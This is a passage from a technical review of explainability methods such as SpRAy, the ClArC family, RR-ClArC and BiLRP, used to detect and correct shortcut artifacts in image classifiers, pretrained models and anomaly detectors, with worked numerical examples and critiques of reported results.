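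Pretrained features also have drawbacks. The VGG-16 combination produced 174 clusters for the 28 planted faults it found, so an engineer would see each fault about six times. Its coverage also fell from 100% to 85% when a fault made up less than 18% of the failed images, and no method did well on faults below 5%.

### What came after HUDD

Another follow-up, SEDE, keeps HUDD's clusters but aims to describe them automatically. Attaoui and colleagues explain that it uses a simulator to generate images similar to those in each cluster, then derives rules from the simulator settings that produced them. Engineers could use these rules to decide which images to collect or simulate, instead of guessing from examples.

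Two papers from 2026 also cluster errors, but without using relevance. *CAFD* uses VGG-16 features and a clustering method that looks for dense groups to estimate how many distinct faults an image network has. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* compares clustering methods on several datasets, including film reviews. It also tests HUDD's assumption that each cluster represents a separate fault. Retraining on most of the examples from one cluster fixed that cluster's fault but not those of other clusters. Fahmy and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so their results don't show whether HUDD's clusters behave the same way.

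### Artifacts that produce right answers

All these methods need errors, so they can miss a Clever Hans predictor. The Fisher vector classifier was right about the photographs in which it recognised a horse by the copyright tag, so HUDD would have discarded them at the start. SpRAy could find the tag because it also clusters the heatmaps of correct predictions.

HUDD might still find an artifact indirectly if it misleads the network on some test pictures. In the study of cats and dogs, for example, some cats had the logo and some dogs lacked it. The logo would be easy to notice in a cluster of cats mistaken for dogs, but a cluster of dogs mistaken for cats would be harder to interpret because the shared feature would be the logo's absence. If every dog in the test set had the logo and no cat did, the shortcut would cause no errors for HUDD to cluster.

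## ImageNet and skin-lesion images with artifacts

Unlike HUDD, SpRAy can find artifacts that lead a network to correct answers, but its first version required a person to compare the eigenvalues of every class by eye. This is feasible for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Anders and colleagues automated the comparison and then repaired the networks, which the PASCAL VOC studies had not done. Their paper, first released as a preprint and published in *Information Fusion* in 2022, introduced the first two versions of ClArC. Later work by the same Berlin group tried to make the repairs more thorough and limit the damage they can do on clean images.

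### Ranking a thousand classes

SpRAy's eigenvectors give each heatmap a position in a space where similar heatmaps lie close together. Anders and colleagues cluster these positions and use Fisher discriminant analysis to score how well the clusters separate, comparing the spread between clusters with the spread inside them.

Suppose four heatmaps lie on a line at 1, 3, 9 and 11 and form two clusters. The cluster centres, 2 and 10, are each 4 away from the overall average of 6, and the squares of these distances add up to 32. Each heatmap is 1 away from its own centre, so the squares within the clusters add up to 4, and the ratio of the first sum to the second is 8. If the second cluster lay at 3 and 5 instead, the ratio would be only 0.5. The real score uses several dimensions and a normalised scale. Anders and colleagues average it over different numbers of clusters to get a score τ for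 each class, and a person starts with the classes that score highest.

To check the ranking, they looked for suspicious features in the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a higher τ usually went with a suspected artifact. In the other two groups, τ barely predicted suspected artifacts, which they attributed to artifacts being rare there. They call a high τ an excellent indicator, which is a little generous because the ranking also failed on the random classes, which could have any score. τ is sensible for deciding which classes to inspect first, but a low τ doesn't show that a class is free of artifacts.

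To test SpRAy against known answers, the researchers made ten versions of a standard collection of white handwritten digits. In each version, they gave a fifth of the examples of one digit a distinctive colour, then trained a separate network. They then coloured every test digit to find out which networks relied on the colour. Accuracy had been 98% to 99% on white digits, but it fell below 30% for the networks whose coloured digit was 0, 3, 6, 7 or 9, all of which had a high τ. The network for 1 also had a high τ, although the colour affected it much less. The network for 8 often misclassified coloured digits as 8s, but its τ was close to zero, so SpRAy would have missed that fault.

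Activations without relevance may help even less. In another experiment, Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 and looked for outliers among the activations of the aeroplane class. The outlier scores were barely better than chance at finding the patched pictures. The same procedure worked perfectly when they put the patch on pictures from all classes and relabelled those as aeroplanes, presumably because pictures of other things are outliers among aeroplanes even without a patch. They didn't run SpRAy on these pictures, so this isn't a direct comparison.

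### What turned up in ImageNet

The network under study was a VGG-16 that others had already trained on ImageNet. Its heatmaps led the researchers to these artifacts, among others:

| Class | Suspected artifact |
|---|---|
| Laptop | The same computer-drawn lid, always from the same angle on a white background |
| Mountain bike | A grey border with a watermark |
| Garbage truck | A watermark in the bottom left corner |
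| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre, and a Latin-letter watermark at the bottom right |
| Jigsaw puzzle | Outlines of puzzle pieces, always in the same places |
| Stole (a kind of shawl) | Mannequin heads, and pictures with rounded corners |
| Ocarina | A coloured pattern |
| Swimming trunks | Men's upper bodies |

Some of these artifacts show up better in heatmaps for internal layers than in heatmaps of the pixels. The laptop lid covers roughly the same pixels every time, and τ for laptops was highest at the input. Upper bodies vary in position and pose, and τ for swimming trunks was highest at an intermediate layer. Even at that layer, the two most distinct of the 32 clusters contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and the cluster of upper bodies ranked third.

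People may also disagree about what counts as an artifact. A bare chest is a reasonable clue that a holiday photograph shows swimming trunks, and interlocking pieces nearly define a jigsaw puzzle. The laptop lid and the watermarks are more clearly artifacts.

### An artifact as a direction

To stop a network from relying on an artifact, someone first has to describe the artifact in a form that a computer can add or remove. Copying the pixels is enough for a watermark, but no fixed set of pixels describes a mannequin head, so Anders and colleagues use a concept activation vector, which Been Kim and others proposed in 2018.

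They take pictures of one class with the artifact, usually from a SpRAy cluster, and pictures of the same class without it. For both sets, they record the network's activations a at one layer. Then they train a linear classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), to tell the two sets apart. Its weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, are the concept activation vector v. The sum of each activation times its scaled weight, written vᵀa, measures how far a picture lies in the artifact's direction.

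For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and v is (0.6, 0.8). Clean pictures have average activations of (1, 5), so their average position along v is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6. Pictures with the artifact have average activations of (8, 6), so their average position is 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 6 = 9.6.

The direction may capture the wrong thing, so the researchers check it with LRP. They treat vᵀa as the output score and compute its heatmap, where the relevance should fall on the artifact. For the stole, a direction from layer 4 of VGG-16 responded to both the mannequin head and the shawl, while one from layer 10 responded almost only to the head. For the laptop, layer 4 worked better. Its direction picked out the whole outline of the lid, while the one from layer 10 picked out only the corners.

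### Adding the artifact or taking it away

Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the artifact to examples of every class and continues training. If z⁺ is the average activation of pictures with the artifact, it changes the activations a to:

a′ = a + (vᵀz⁺ − vᵀa) v

In the example, a picture with activations (5, 2) lies at 4.6 along v. Moving it to 9.6 means adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which gives (8, 6), while its label stays the same. If cartons and garbage trucks now have "mannequin heads" as often as stoles do, the head no longer predicts any class, and further training makes the later layers rely more on other evidence. The researchers keep the weights up to the chosen layer fixed because changing them would change what v represents.

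Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) does the opposite. It uses z⁻, the average activation of clean pictures, and applies the correction to every picture while the network is in use:

a′ = a − (vᵀa − vᵀz⁻) v

A picture with the artifact and activations (8, 6) moves back from 9.6 to 4.6 and ends at (5, 2). P-ClArC needs no training beyond the SVM, but this also means the network does not learn better features. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the method suppresses an artifact rather than unlearning it.

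P-ClArC depends on the strong assumption that everything else the network represents lies at right angles to v. Suppose a clean picture has activations (4, 9) for reasons unrelated to the artifact. Its position along v is also 9.6, so the correction moves it to (1, 5), the activations of the average clean picture, and erases whatever made it different from that average. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the same condition for keeping accuracy on clean images.

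### Repairing the digit networks

A-ClArC performs best on the coloured digits. If a fifth of the zeros are blue in training, a network can learn that blue means zero. When every test digit is blue, a network that relies entirely on colour classifies every digit as zero and is right about a tenth of the time. Anders and colleagues trained such networks for ten more rounds with a fifth of the examples of every digit coloured blue.

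| Network | Accuracy with a fifth of one digit coloured | Accuracy with every digit coloured |
|---|---|---|
| Before A-ClArC | About 99% | As low as 10%, depending on the digit |
| After A-ClArC | About 99% | Close to 99% |

The repair barely reduced performance on ordinary digits. However, the researchers had added the colour themselves and could reproduce it exactly. When an artifact occurs naturally, the accuracy of its description limits how well the repair can work.

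They also tested P-ClArC on coloured digits, with a direction estimated from examples of a single digit. The corrected networks did better than the originals when every test digit was coloured, but the results varied widely. With a random direction instead of v, accuracy was much lower than with no correction.

### What the repairs did on ImageNet

For ImageNet, the researchers cut the artifacts out of affected pictures and pasted them into training pictures from 100 classes. They compared each repaired network with a control that was also trained for ten extra rounds, on unaltered pictures. They tested both networks with the artifact pasted into every test picture.

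The control's accuracy collapsed on the jigsaw pattern, while the repaired network's stayed at about 50%. The repair also clearly helped with the Chinese characters on cartons and helped slightly with mannequin heads. It made little difference for the watermarks on garbage trucks and in the corner of the carton pictures, or for the rounded corners, but these artifacts had hardly affected the control either. Accuracy on the original pictures didn't visibly fall in any of these cases.

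They then repeated the experiment with concept activation vectors, and the gains looked far larger, with the repaired networks doing much better than the controls on all four artifacts tested. But the test simulated the artifact by adding v, the same direction the networks had just learned to ignore, so it would give a good result even if v described something else. For example, the repaired network for the ocarina class did well in the test, but its heatmaps still had relevance on parts of the coloured pattern, apparently because v had captured the pattern only partly.

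This problem is more direct with P-ClArC, because adding any amount of v to the activations raises vᵀa by the same amount, which the formula then subtracts. For the stole at layer 4, adding v lowered the average normalised score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48, and P-ClArC brought it back to 0.87. This recovery largely follows from the algebra. A more useful finding is that P-ClArC changed the average scores on unmodified pictures by at most 0.03. Anders and colleagues know that such tests can't show whether v is the right direction, and they rely on heatmaps for that.

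### Coloured patches beside moles

ISIC 2019 contains 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled as melanoma or other conditions. Some of the photographs show a brightly coloured patch, or band-aid, beside the lesion. All of these are in the largest class, melanocytic nevus, which is a harmless mole. A network that treats a patch as evidence of a mole could therefore miss a cancer in a patient wearing one.

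Anders and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on these images, and it correctly classified 82.15% of held-out images. They computed a direction for the patches and added it to the activations of images of all kinds. The figures are the network's average probabilities.

| Layer | Condition | Correct class | Mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Nothing added | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 4 | Patch direction added | 0.30 | 0.94 |
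| 4 | Added, then P-ClArC | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 10 | Patch direction added | 0.11 | 0.94 |

The average probability for moles is 0.51 without any change because about half the images show moles. Adding the direction made the network classify almost every image as a mole, so the network does use what the direction represents as evidence for that class. P-ClArC restored the probabilities at layer 4, and Anders and colleagues report the same for layer 10.

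The recovery again follows mostly from the algebra. These are also training images, which explains why the network gave the correct class 0.97 on average. They report no accuracy on held-out images after the repair, so the loss of accuracy on clean images is unknown. Overall accuracy did fall on the Adience faces, where they suppressed shirt collars.

The heatmaps are more direct evidence, but they cover only three patched moles. Applying the correction at layer 10 moved relevance from the patch to the mole. When it was applied at layer 4, the mole often lost relevance along with the patch.

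### Why not delete the affected images?

Deleting every image with a patch and retraining would be simpler, and Anders and colleagues consider it reasonable if plenty of data remain. But the deleted photographs also show real moles that the network could have learned from, a loss that matters most in small collections. In a class like jigsaw puzzles, where many pictures contain the pattern, few might remain. Retraining a large network from scratch also takes a lot of computation.

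Another drawback of deletion is that a network that has never seen a patch has not learned to ignore one, so the unfamiliar object may affect its predictions. In the watermark study, networks trained without the logo did slightly worse on the balanced test photographs than networks trained with it on half of each class. This favours keeping the artifact and spreading it evenly across classes, as A-ClArC does. Anders and colleagues did not test deletion.

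### Pasting real patches into other images

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, turned the procedure into a cycle of four steps: find an artifact, locate it, correct the network and test it again. They look for artifacts with SpRAy and with concept relevance propagation, an extension of LRP that shows which parts of which pictures were most relevant to a single feature inside the network. The extension matters because SpRAy found no cluster for one artifact, a metal "L" that marks the left side in X-rays of children's hands. Because the X-rays are scaled to make all hands about the same size, the letter is larger for younger children and so indicates their age.

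The second step allows a better test of a repair, using real patches instead of an abstract direction. To locate a patch, the researchers multiply each activation by its weight in v, treat the products as relevances and propagate them down to the pixels. In the two-neuron example, the activations (8, 6) give relevances of 4.8 and 4.8. The researchers then turn the resulting heatmap into a mask, cut out the patch and paste it into images of other lesions.

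The mask can also be used for another repair, "right for the right reasons" (RRR). It continues training with a penalty on the gradient inside the mask, so that changing the artifact's pixels has less effect on the prediction. Pahde and colleagues compared RRR with ClArC on the patches and on text that they added to 10% of the melanoma images as an artificial artifact. The table gives accuracy in percent on test images with the artifact pasted in and on the original test images.

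| Network | Repair | Patch pasted in | Original | Text pasted in | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 71.5 | 80.1 | 19.1 | 86.9 |
| VGG-16 | RRR | 74.4 | 78.0 | 32.4 | 85.4 |
| VGG-16 | P-ClArC | 73.0 | 80.3 | 19.1 | 85.4 |
| VGG-16 | A-ClArC | 73.1 | 78.4 | 21.0 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-18 | None | 76.8 | 83.3 | 35.6 | 89.5 |
| ResNet-18 | RRR | 77.1 | 83.4 | 75.7 | 84.8 |
| ResNet-18 | P-ClArC | 75.9 | 82.5 | 34.4 | 89.1 |
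| ResNet-18 | A-ClArC | 76.2 | 81.1 | 45.3 | 88.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 80.1 | 85.4 | 30.2 | 90.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | RRR | 80.1 | 84.6 | 65.9 | 89.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | P-ClArC | 80.4 | 85.5 | 29.8 | 90.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | A-ClArC | 80.1 | 84.9 | 79.4 | 87.3 |

The repairs helped little with the real patches. Pasting in a patch lowered the unrepaired networks' scores by 5 to 9 points. The best repair in the table recovered 2.9 of those points but lowered the score on the original images by 2.1. Part of the loss can't be repaired, because a pasted patch may cover the lesion. The researchers also retrained only the last layers. On the artificial text, RRR and A-ClArC recovered much more in two of the three networks, while P-ClArC didn't help.

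Changes in relevance sometimes didn't match changes in accuracy. A-ClArC raised EfficientNet's accuracy on images with the text from 30.2% to 79.4%, but the text's share of the relevance rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. In VGG-16, RRR cut that share from 76.3% to 12.0%, but accuracy rose only to 32.4%. This agrees with Clark and colleagues' finding that relevance on an artifact is a poor measure of how much a network depends on it. A fall in relevance after RRR is especially weak evidence of reduced dependence, because RRR penalizes the gradient in the artifact's region.

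Pahde and colleagues repeated the cycle on VGG-16, using RRR to correct for the ink of skin markers, then for patches and then for rulers, while keeping the earlier penalties in place. Accuracy on images with the artifact pasted in rose from 71.8% to 72.4% for ink, from 71.5% to 74.5% for patches and from 68.7% to 71.8% for rulers. Accuracy on the original images fell from 80.1% to 79.9%. Correcting for ink alone had already lowered the relevance on patches from 45.5% to 35.0%, possibly because the network represents the two in overlapping ways. The researchers saw no new artifact replace the old ones, but they warn that this could happen if more of the network is retrained.

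### Penalising the gradient inside the network

A mask is no use for an artifact that covers the whole picture, such as a change in brightness. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, moved the penalty from the pixels to an internal layer. Their method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), continues training with an extra term:

L = (∇f(a) · v)²

∇f(a) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's activations. If the gradient is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 2 and the penalty is 4. If the gradient is (4, −3), the dot product is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 and there is no penalty, because a small step along v leaves the output unchanged. This penalty directly targets the network's sensitivity to v, whereas A-ClArC only gives the network an incentive to use other features.

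RR-ClArC's penalty can also be applied only to selected classes. Dreyer and colleagues added a timestamp to ImageNet pictures of tench, a fish. A network should not use the timestamp to recognise a tench, but features that respond to digits help it recognise a digital clock. A-ClArC and P-ClArC act on all classes, and accuracy clearly fell on those that depend on such features. RR-ClArC, applied only to the tench class, did not reduce accuracy on them.

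Dreyer and colleagues changed the way of finding v, too. An SVM looks for the direction that best separates two groups, which need not be the direction that leads from one group to the other. It's the same problem as with suppressor variables, which can get large weights although they contain no signal. In the two-neuron example, the averages of the two groups differ by (8, 6) − (1, 5) = (7, 1), which is 45 degrees away from (0.6, 0.8). That is why P-ClArC moved the average artifact picture to (5, 2) and not to the clean average of (1, 5). The replacement, called a signal-CAV, is:

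v = Σ (a − ā)(t − t̄)

The label t is 1 for pictures with the artifact and 0 for the others, and ā and t̄ are averages. This vector points in the same direction as the difference between the two groups' average activations, which is (7, 1) here. To test which method gave the better direction, the researchers added artifacts to pictures and measured the average change in activations. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between v and that change was over 0.9 for signal-CAVs and below 0.6 for SVMs and related methods.

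For the skin lesions, they used an artifact that is almost invisible, a hidden message written into the least significant bits of the pixel values. They put it into training images of a single class, then tested accuracy on clean images and with the message in every image:

| Repair | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, message | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, message | EfficientNet-B0, clean | EfficientNet-B0, message |
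|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 34.9 | 81.8 | 56.8 | 84.2 | 62.9 |
| RRR | 76.7 | 42.8 | 78.7 | 61.1 | 83.1 | 68.7 |
| P-ClArC | 75.1 | 49.0 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 19.7 | 29.6 |
| A-ClArC | 75.2 | 49.5 | 77.1 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 72.8 |
| RR-ClArC | 74.3 | 57.0 | 78.5 | 71.2 | 78.7 | 75.6 |

RR-ClArC did best on images with the message in all three networks. But it lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.9 to 5.5 points, a larger drop than the paper suggests when it describes the method as not significantly harmful. P-ClArC reduced EfficientNet's clean accuracy from 84.2% to 19.7%, less than half the accuracy of answering "mole" every time.

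Accuracy on clean images doesn't always fall. When every ImageNet picture contained the timestamp, RR-ClArC raised accuracy from 43.5% to 62.6% on VGG-16 and from 53.2% to 70.8% on EfficientNet, while accuracy on clean pictures changed by at most 0.2 points. Perhaps the timestamp is easier to separate from the features that the network needs. RR-ClArC increased VGG-16's training time by about 20%, compared with 73% for RRR. Dreyer and colleagues didn't test RR-ClArC on the coloured patches, so its skin-lesion results are for an artifact that wouldn't occur by accident in a clinic.

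### Correcting only some of the images

P-ClArC harms predictions on clean images because it corrects those images too. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) therefore introduce reactive ClArC (R-ClArC), which applies the correction only when a set condition is met. The condition can be that the network has predicted a class associated with the artifact, or that a separate classifier has detected the artifact. If a network has learned several artifacts, R-ClArC removes only those whose conditions are met. Like P-ClArC, it needs no retraining, but each correction requires running part of the network a second time.

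The class condition is useful when a feature is an artifact for one class and valid evidence for another. Hurdles are an artifact in pictures of horses, and their direction in the network resembles the direction for stripes. Suppressing the hurdle direction everywhere would make zebras harder to recognise. If the correction applies only when the network predicts "horse", the network can still use stripes as evidence in images it already recognises as zebras.

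The other condition works only if the detector uses information that v doesn't contain. Bareeva and colleagues suggest concept activation vectors for detection, but a detector based on v alone would repeat the original mistake. The clean picture at (4, 9) lies as far along v as the pictures with the artifact, so the detector would flag it and the correction would erase it.

They confirmed by measurement that v is often inaccurate. They pasted bright reflections into clean skin-lesion images and compared the resulting change in a ResNet-18's activations with v. When v was computed from ordinary images in the collection, the similarity was 0.47 for directions based on group differences and 0.33 for those from a linear classifier. When v was computed from pairs of images that differed only in the reflection, the similarities rose to 0.62 and 0.34. Bareeva and colleagues report that the reactive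 version reduced the damage while reliance on artifacts stayed low, both on ISIC 2019 and on computer-generated pictures of birds.

### Finding the images that were missed

All these methods need a list of images that contain the artifact, and a SpRAy cluster rarely contains every one. The rest end up among the "clean" images and distort the repair. For example, if the clean set has 400 artifact-free images at 4.6 along v and 100 overlooked images with the artifact at 9.6, its average is 5.6, and P-ClArC leaves a fifth of the artifact in place.

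*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), a later study by Pahde's team, extends Reveal to Revise to deal with this. The extended method trains a concept activation vector on the images found so far and uses it to compute a bias score for every image without an artifact label. High scores point to further affected images. The method then trains a new vector with the corrected labels and uses it to locate the artifact in each image before the repair begins.

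The search starts from v, so it favours images that resemble the ones already found. If v represents the mole as well as the patch, images of ordinary moles will also score highly, and adding them to the list would make the next vector worse. Someone should check the new images before relabelling them.

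## Models pretrained without labels

The repairs described so far each corrected one classifier. Many classifiers, however, start from a network that someone else pretrained without class labels, and a fault in that network can affect every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such faults in four pretrained image models, and for similar faults in software that detects manufacturing defects, in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). A version of this preprint appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

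A model pretrained without labels turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its representation. Developers then train a simple classifier on the representations of a few labelled pictures. None of the numbers in a representation is a class score, so the pretrained model has no class score for LRP to divide. Researchers can instead explain why the model gives two pictures similar representations, or why a detector flags a picture as unusual.

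### Relevance for pairs of inputs

A common measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies two representations number by number and adds up the products. BiLRP, which Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, divides this total among pairs of inputs, one from each picture. If R_ik is the relevance of input i for the k-th number in one picture's representation, and R′_jk is the relevance of input j for the same number in the other picture's, the pair receives:

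R_ij = Σ_k R_ik R′_jk

The hidden neurons a and b of the small network worked by hand can serve as a representation. Picture P has inputs 1 and 2 and the representation (3, 1). The basic rule divides a's 3 into 1 and 2, and b's 1 into 2 and −1. Picture Q has inputs 2 and 1 and the representation (3, 3.5). Here a's 3 splits into 2 and 1, and b's 3.5 into 4 and −0.5. The similarity is 3 × 3 + 1 × 3.5 = 12.5, and the pairs receive:

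| | Input 1 of Q | Input 2 of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 of P | 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 | 1 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0 |
| Input 2 of P | 2 × 2 + (−1) × 4 = 0 | 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2.5 |

The four values add up to the similarity, 12.5, as they always do in a ReLU network without biases. Most of the similarity comes from input 1 being present in both pictures.

BiLRP needs a separate LRP run for every number in each representation. To save time, Eberle and colleagues compressed the last feature layer of VGG-16 to 100 numbers. They also combined pixels into patches, because two photographs have too many pairs of pixels to draw.

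BiLRP was tested on a task with a known answer, where a small network had to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences. With the basic rule, it connected the matching digits but also produced some false negative connections. The gamma rule with γ = 0.09 reduced these considerably. On real pictures, some results were unexpected. For example, in a video of a footballer taking a corner kick, VGG-16 treated neighbouring frames as similar partly because of the motionless corner flag. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), researchers have since applied BiLRP to models that compare texts.

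### Annotations on chest X-rays

CLIP is a widely used model that learned to match images from the internet with their accompanying text. PubMedCLIP is a version fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues used it to simulate the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all taken before the pandemic, with 535 from a public collection on GitHub, of which 342 showed COVID-19. They then trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations of these X-rays.

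The classifier's average accuracy on positive and negative test images was 88.6%. It raised a false alarm on 14% of the 70 negative images, or about ten. All of these false alarms were on the 25 negative images from GitHub, a rate of 40%. It classified all 45 NIH images correctly.

BiLRP indicated that PubMedCLIP treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of text-like annotations. Ordinary LRP heatmaps for the classifier also highlighted annotations. On negative images, the evidence against COVID-19 was in the upper right corner, where NIH images are marked. Negative images from GitHub have different markings, which may be why the classifier so often called them positive.

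This explanation is plausible, but the preprint doesn't report testing it by blanking out the annotations. Such a test matters because conspicuous marks can receive relevance even in networks that don't rely on them. The two collections also differ in other ways, and since every NIH image was negative, any sign of which collection an image came from would have helped the classifier.

### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

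The evidence is better for general image models, where the researchers edited the pictures. They compared four ResNet-50 models: CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and a network trained on ImageNet labels. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn from altered copies of pictures, without text. On top of each of the four, the researchers trained one classifier for 8 kinds of truck and another for 16 kinds of fish, using ImageNet photographs.

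BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two images of garbage trucks by a logo in the bottom left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. In photographs of anglers with their catch, all three models matched the people instead of the fish. CLIP relied on their faces and the other two on their bodies.

To test this, the researchers added the logo to every truck photograph. For fish, they selected the photographs with people in them and reweighted the classes so that a person's presence no longer suggested a particular fish. The table gives accuracy in percent.

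| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The logo misled CLIP. When every truck had the logo, mistaking trucks for garbage trucks accounted for 55.1% of CLIP's errors, but less than 15% of the other models' errors.

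The fish results are harder to interpret. Every model did worse on both groups of photographs than on the original set. Splitting a set in two can't cause this by itself, so the reweighting must account for part of the drop. The network trained with labels lost 4.3 points on photographs without people, more than SimCLR lost on those with people. Only Barlow Twins stands out, with a loss of 7.5 points. The models differ more clearly in their errors. On photographs with people, more than 70% of SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' mistakes were predictions of one of the six fish that people most often pose with, compared with 55.4% for the network trained with labels.

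The researchers repaired CLIP by removing the outputs of the early-layer filters that respond most to text, whereas P-ClArC subtracts a single direction from the activations. Removing five filters raised accuracy on trucks with the logo from 80.5% to 85.0% and left accuracy on the original photographs at 85.2%. Removing 20 reduced both figures to 81.2%, so the number of filters removed has to be limited.

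The preprint tests the repaired model only on trucks. Text is a useful clue in many other tasks, such as recognising road signs, so the repair may well make CLIP worse at them. The preprint reports no repair for the fish or the X-rays.

### Relevance for an anomaly score

Factories have many pictures of flawless products but few of each possible defect, so they often use anomaly detectors, which learn only from flawless examples. A simple detector called D2Neighbors compares a new picture x with each flawless picture u_j. It adds up the squared differences between their pixels to get d_j, and then computes a score:

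o = −(1/κ) log((1/N) Σ_j exp(−κ d_j))

N is the number of flawless pictures, and κ sets how much more the nearest ones count than the rest. A high score means that even the most similar flawless pictures are quite different from x. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (2018) had already used a minimum distance to explain an older type of detector.

LRP first divides the score among the flawless pictures, and the nearest ones get the most. It then divides each picture's share R_j among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences:

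R_j = o × exp(−κ d_j) / Σ_l exp(−κ d_l)

R_i = Σ_j R_j (x_i − u_ij)² / d_j

Suppose a new picture has two pixels with the values 2 and 4, and the only flawless picture has the values 1 and 1. The differences are 1 and 3, so the score is 1² + 3² = 10, and the pixels receive 1 and 9. A second flawless picture with the values 5 and 3 would also have a squared distance of 10. The score would still be 10, each flawless picture would receive 5, and each pixel would end with 0.5 + 4.5 = 5.

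Kauffmann and colleagues also divide the score by frequency, as Vielhaben and colleagues did for sound. In a picture, low frequencies are broad changes in brightness and high frequencies are fine detail. The differences of 1 and 3 consist of a shift of 2 in both pixels (low frequency) plus an alternation of −1 and 1 (high frequency). The shift receives 2² + 2² = 8 and the alternation receives (−1)² + 1² = 2, again totaling 10.

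### Defects that disappear when pictures improve

The researchers applied this to MVTec-AD, a set of product photographs in 15 categories. They kept the five on which D2Neighbors did well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. Much of the relevance was on the defects, but some was on harmless fine detail, such as wood grain and toothbrush bristles.

The fine detail came partly from the preprocessing. The researchers had shrunk the photographs with a fast method that keeps some pixels and drops the rest, which leaves a lot of noise. When they switched to a better method that smooths the picture as it shrinks it, the share of defective products that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, because the smoothing removed fine detail that had contributed to the scores.

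They also tried blurring every picture before giving it to the detector, in both training and use. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found. A perfect detector scores 1. PatchCore is a more advanced detector that compares features from a pretrained network.

| Detector | Fast shrinking | Smooth shrinking | Fast, with blur | Smooth, with blur |
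|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Absolute differences did worst because many tiny differences can outweigh a defect. If noise changes 100 pixels by 0.1 each and a defect changes one pixel by 3, the absolute differences sum to 10 for the noise and 3 for the defect, while the squared differences sum to 1 and 9.

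This is a rare case in which a heatmap pointed to a fault in the preprocessing and fixing it largely removed the loss. The test favours blurring, though, because smooth shrinking also removes fine detail and so should have little effect on a detector trained on blurred pictures. Blurring wouldn't necessarily help with other changes, such as new lighting, and it could hide hairline cracks. But it also improved PatchCore's results on the original pictures, from 0.92 to 0.97, so the fine detail in these five categories seems to have been mostly noise. Setting a lower threshold for alarms might also have recovered some of the missed defects, since all the scores were lower on the smoother pictures.

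### Why faults arise without labels

In the horse photographs, the fault came from the data, because the copyright tag appeared with one class. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that without labels the training method matters more. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give two random crops of the same picture similar representations. An angler in the middle of a photograph is likely to be in both crops, so the model can match them using features of the person, with little need to represent the fish. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and written words and faces in the pictures help it do so.

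In support of this, BiLRP found that the models used different strategies for the same trucks. But CLIP also learned from different pictures than the other two models, and no experiment changed only the training method. The fault in the truck classifier also depends on labelled data. CLIP makes the logo prominent, but the classifier relies on it only because the logo appears with garbage trucks in ImageNet.

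The argument is stronger for anomaly detectors. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020), one type of detector gave a defective piece of wood a higher anomaly score than a flawless one 94.7% of the time, but its heatmaps matched the marked defects poorly, with a similarity of about 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In pictures with thousands of pixels, the distances to all the training examples are nearly equal, so this detector ends up measuring how far a picture is from the average one. Wood grain differs from the average everywhere, and these differences outweigh a small hole no matter how many training pictures there are.

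As a remedy, the 2020 study averaged the scores of three types of detector with different weaknesses. The combined heatmaps overlapped more with the defects, but the best single detector was still more accurate. The study didn't test whether the combination performs better under changed conditions.

### From one model to many

The linear classifier for X-rays shows how a fault spreads. Its score can be written as a weighted sum of similarities:

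f(x) = Σ_i α_i (similarity of x and x_i) + constant

Here x_i are the training images and α_i are their learned weights. If annotations make two X-rays similar, the annotations also affect the score of this classifier and of any other classifier of this kind built on PubMedCLIP.

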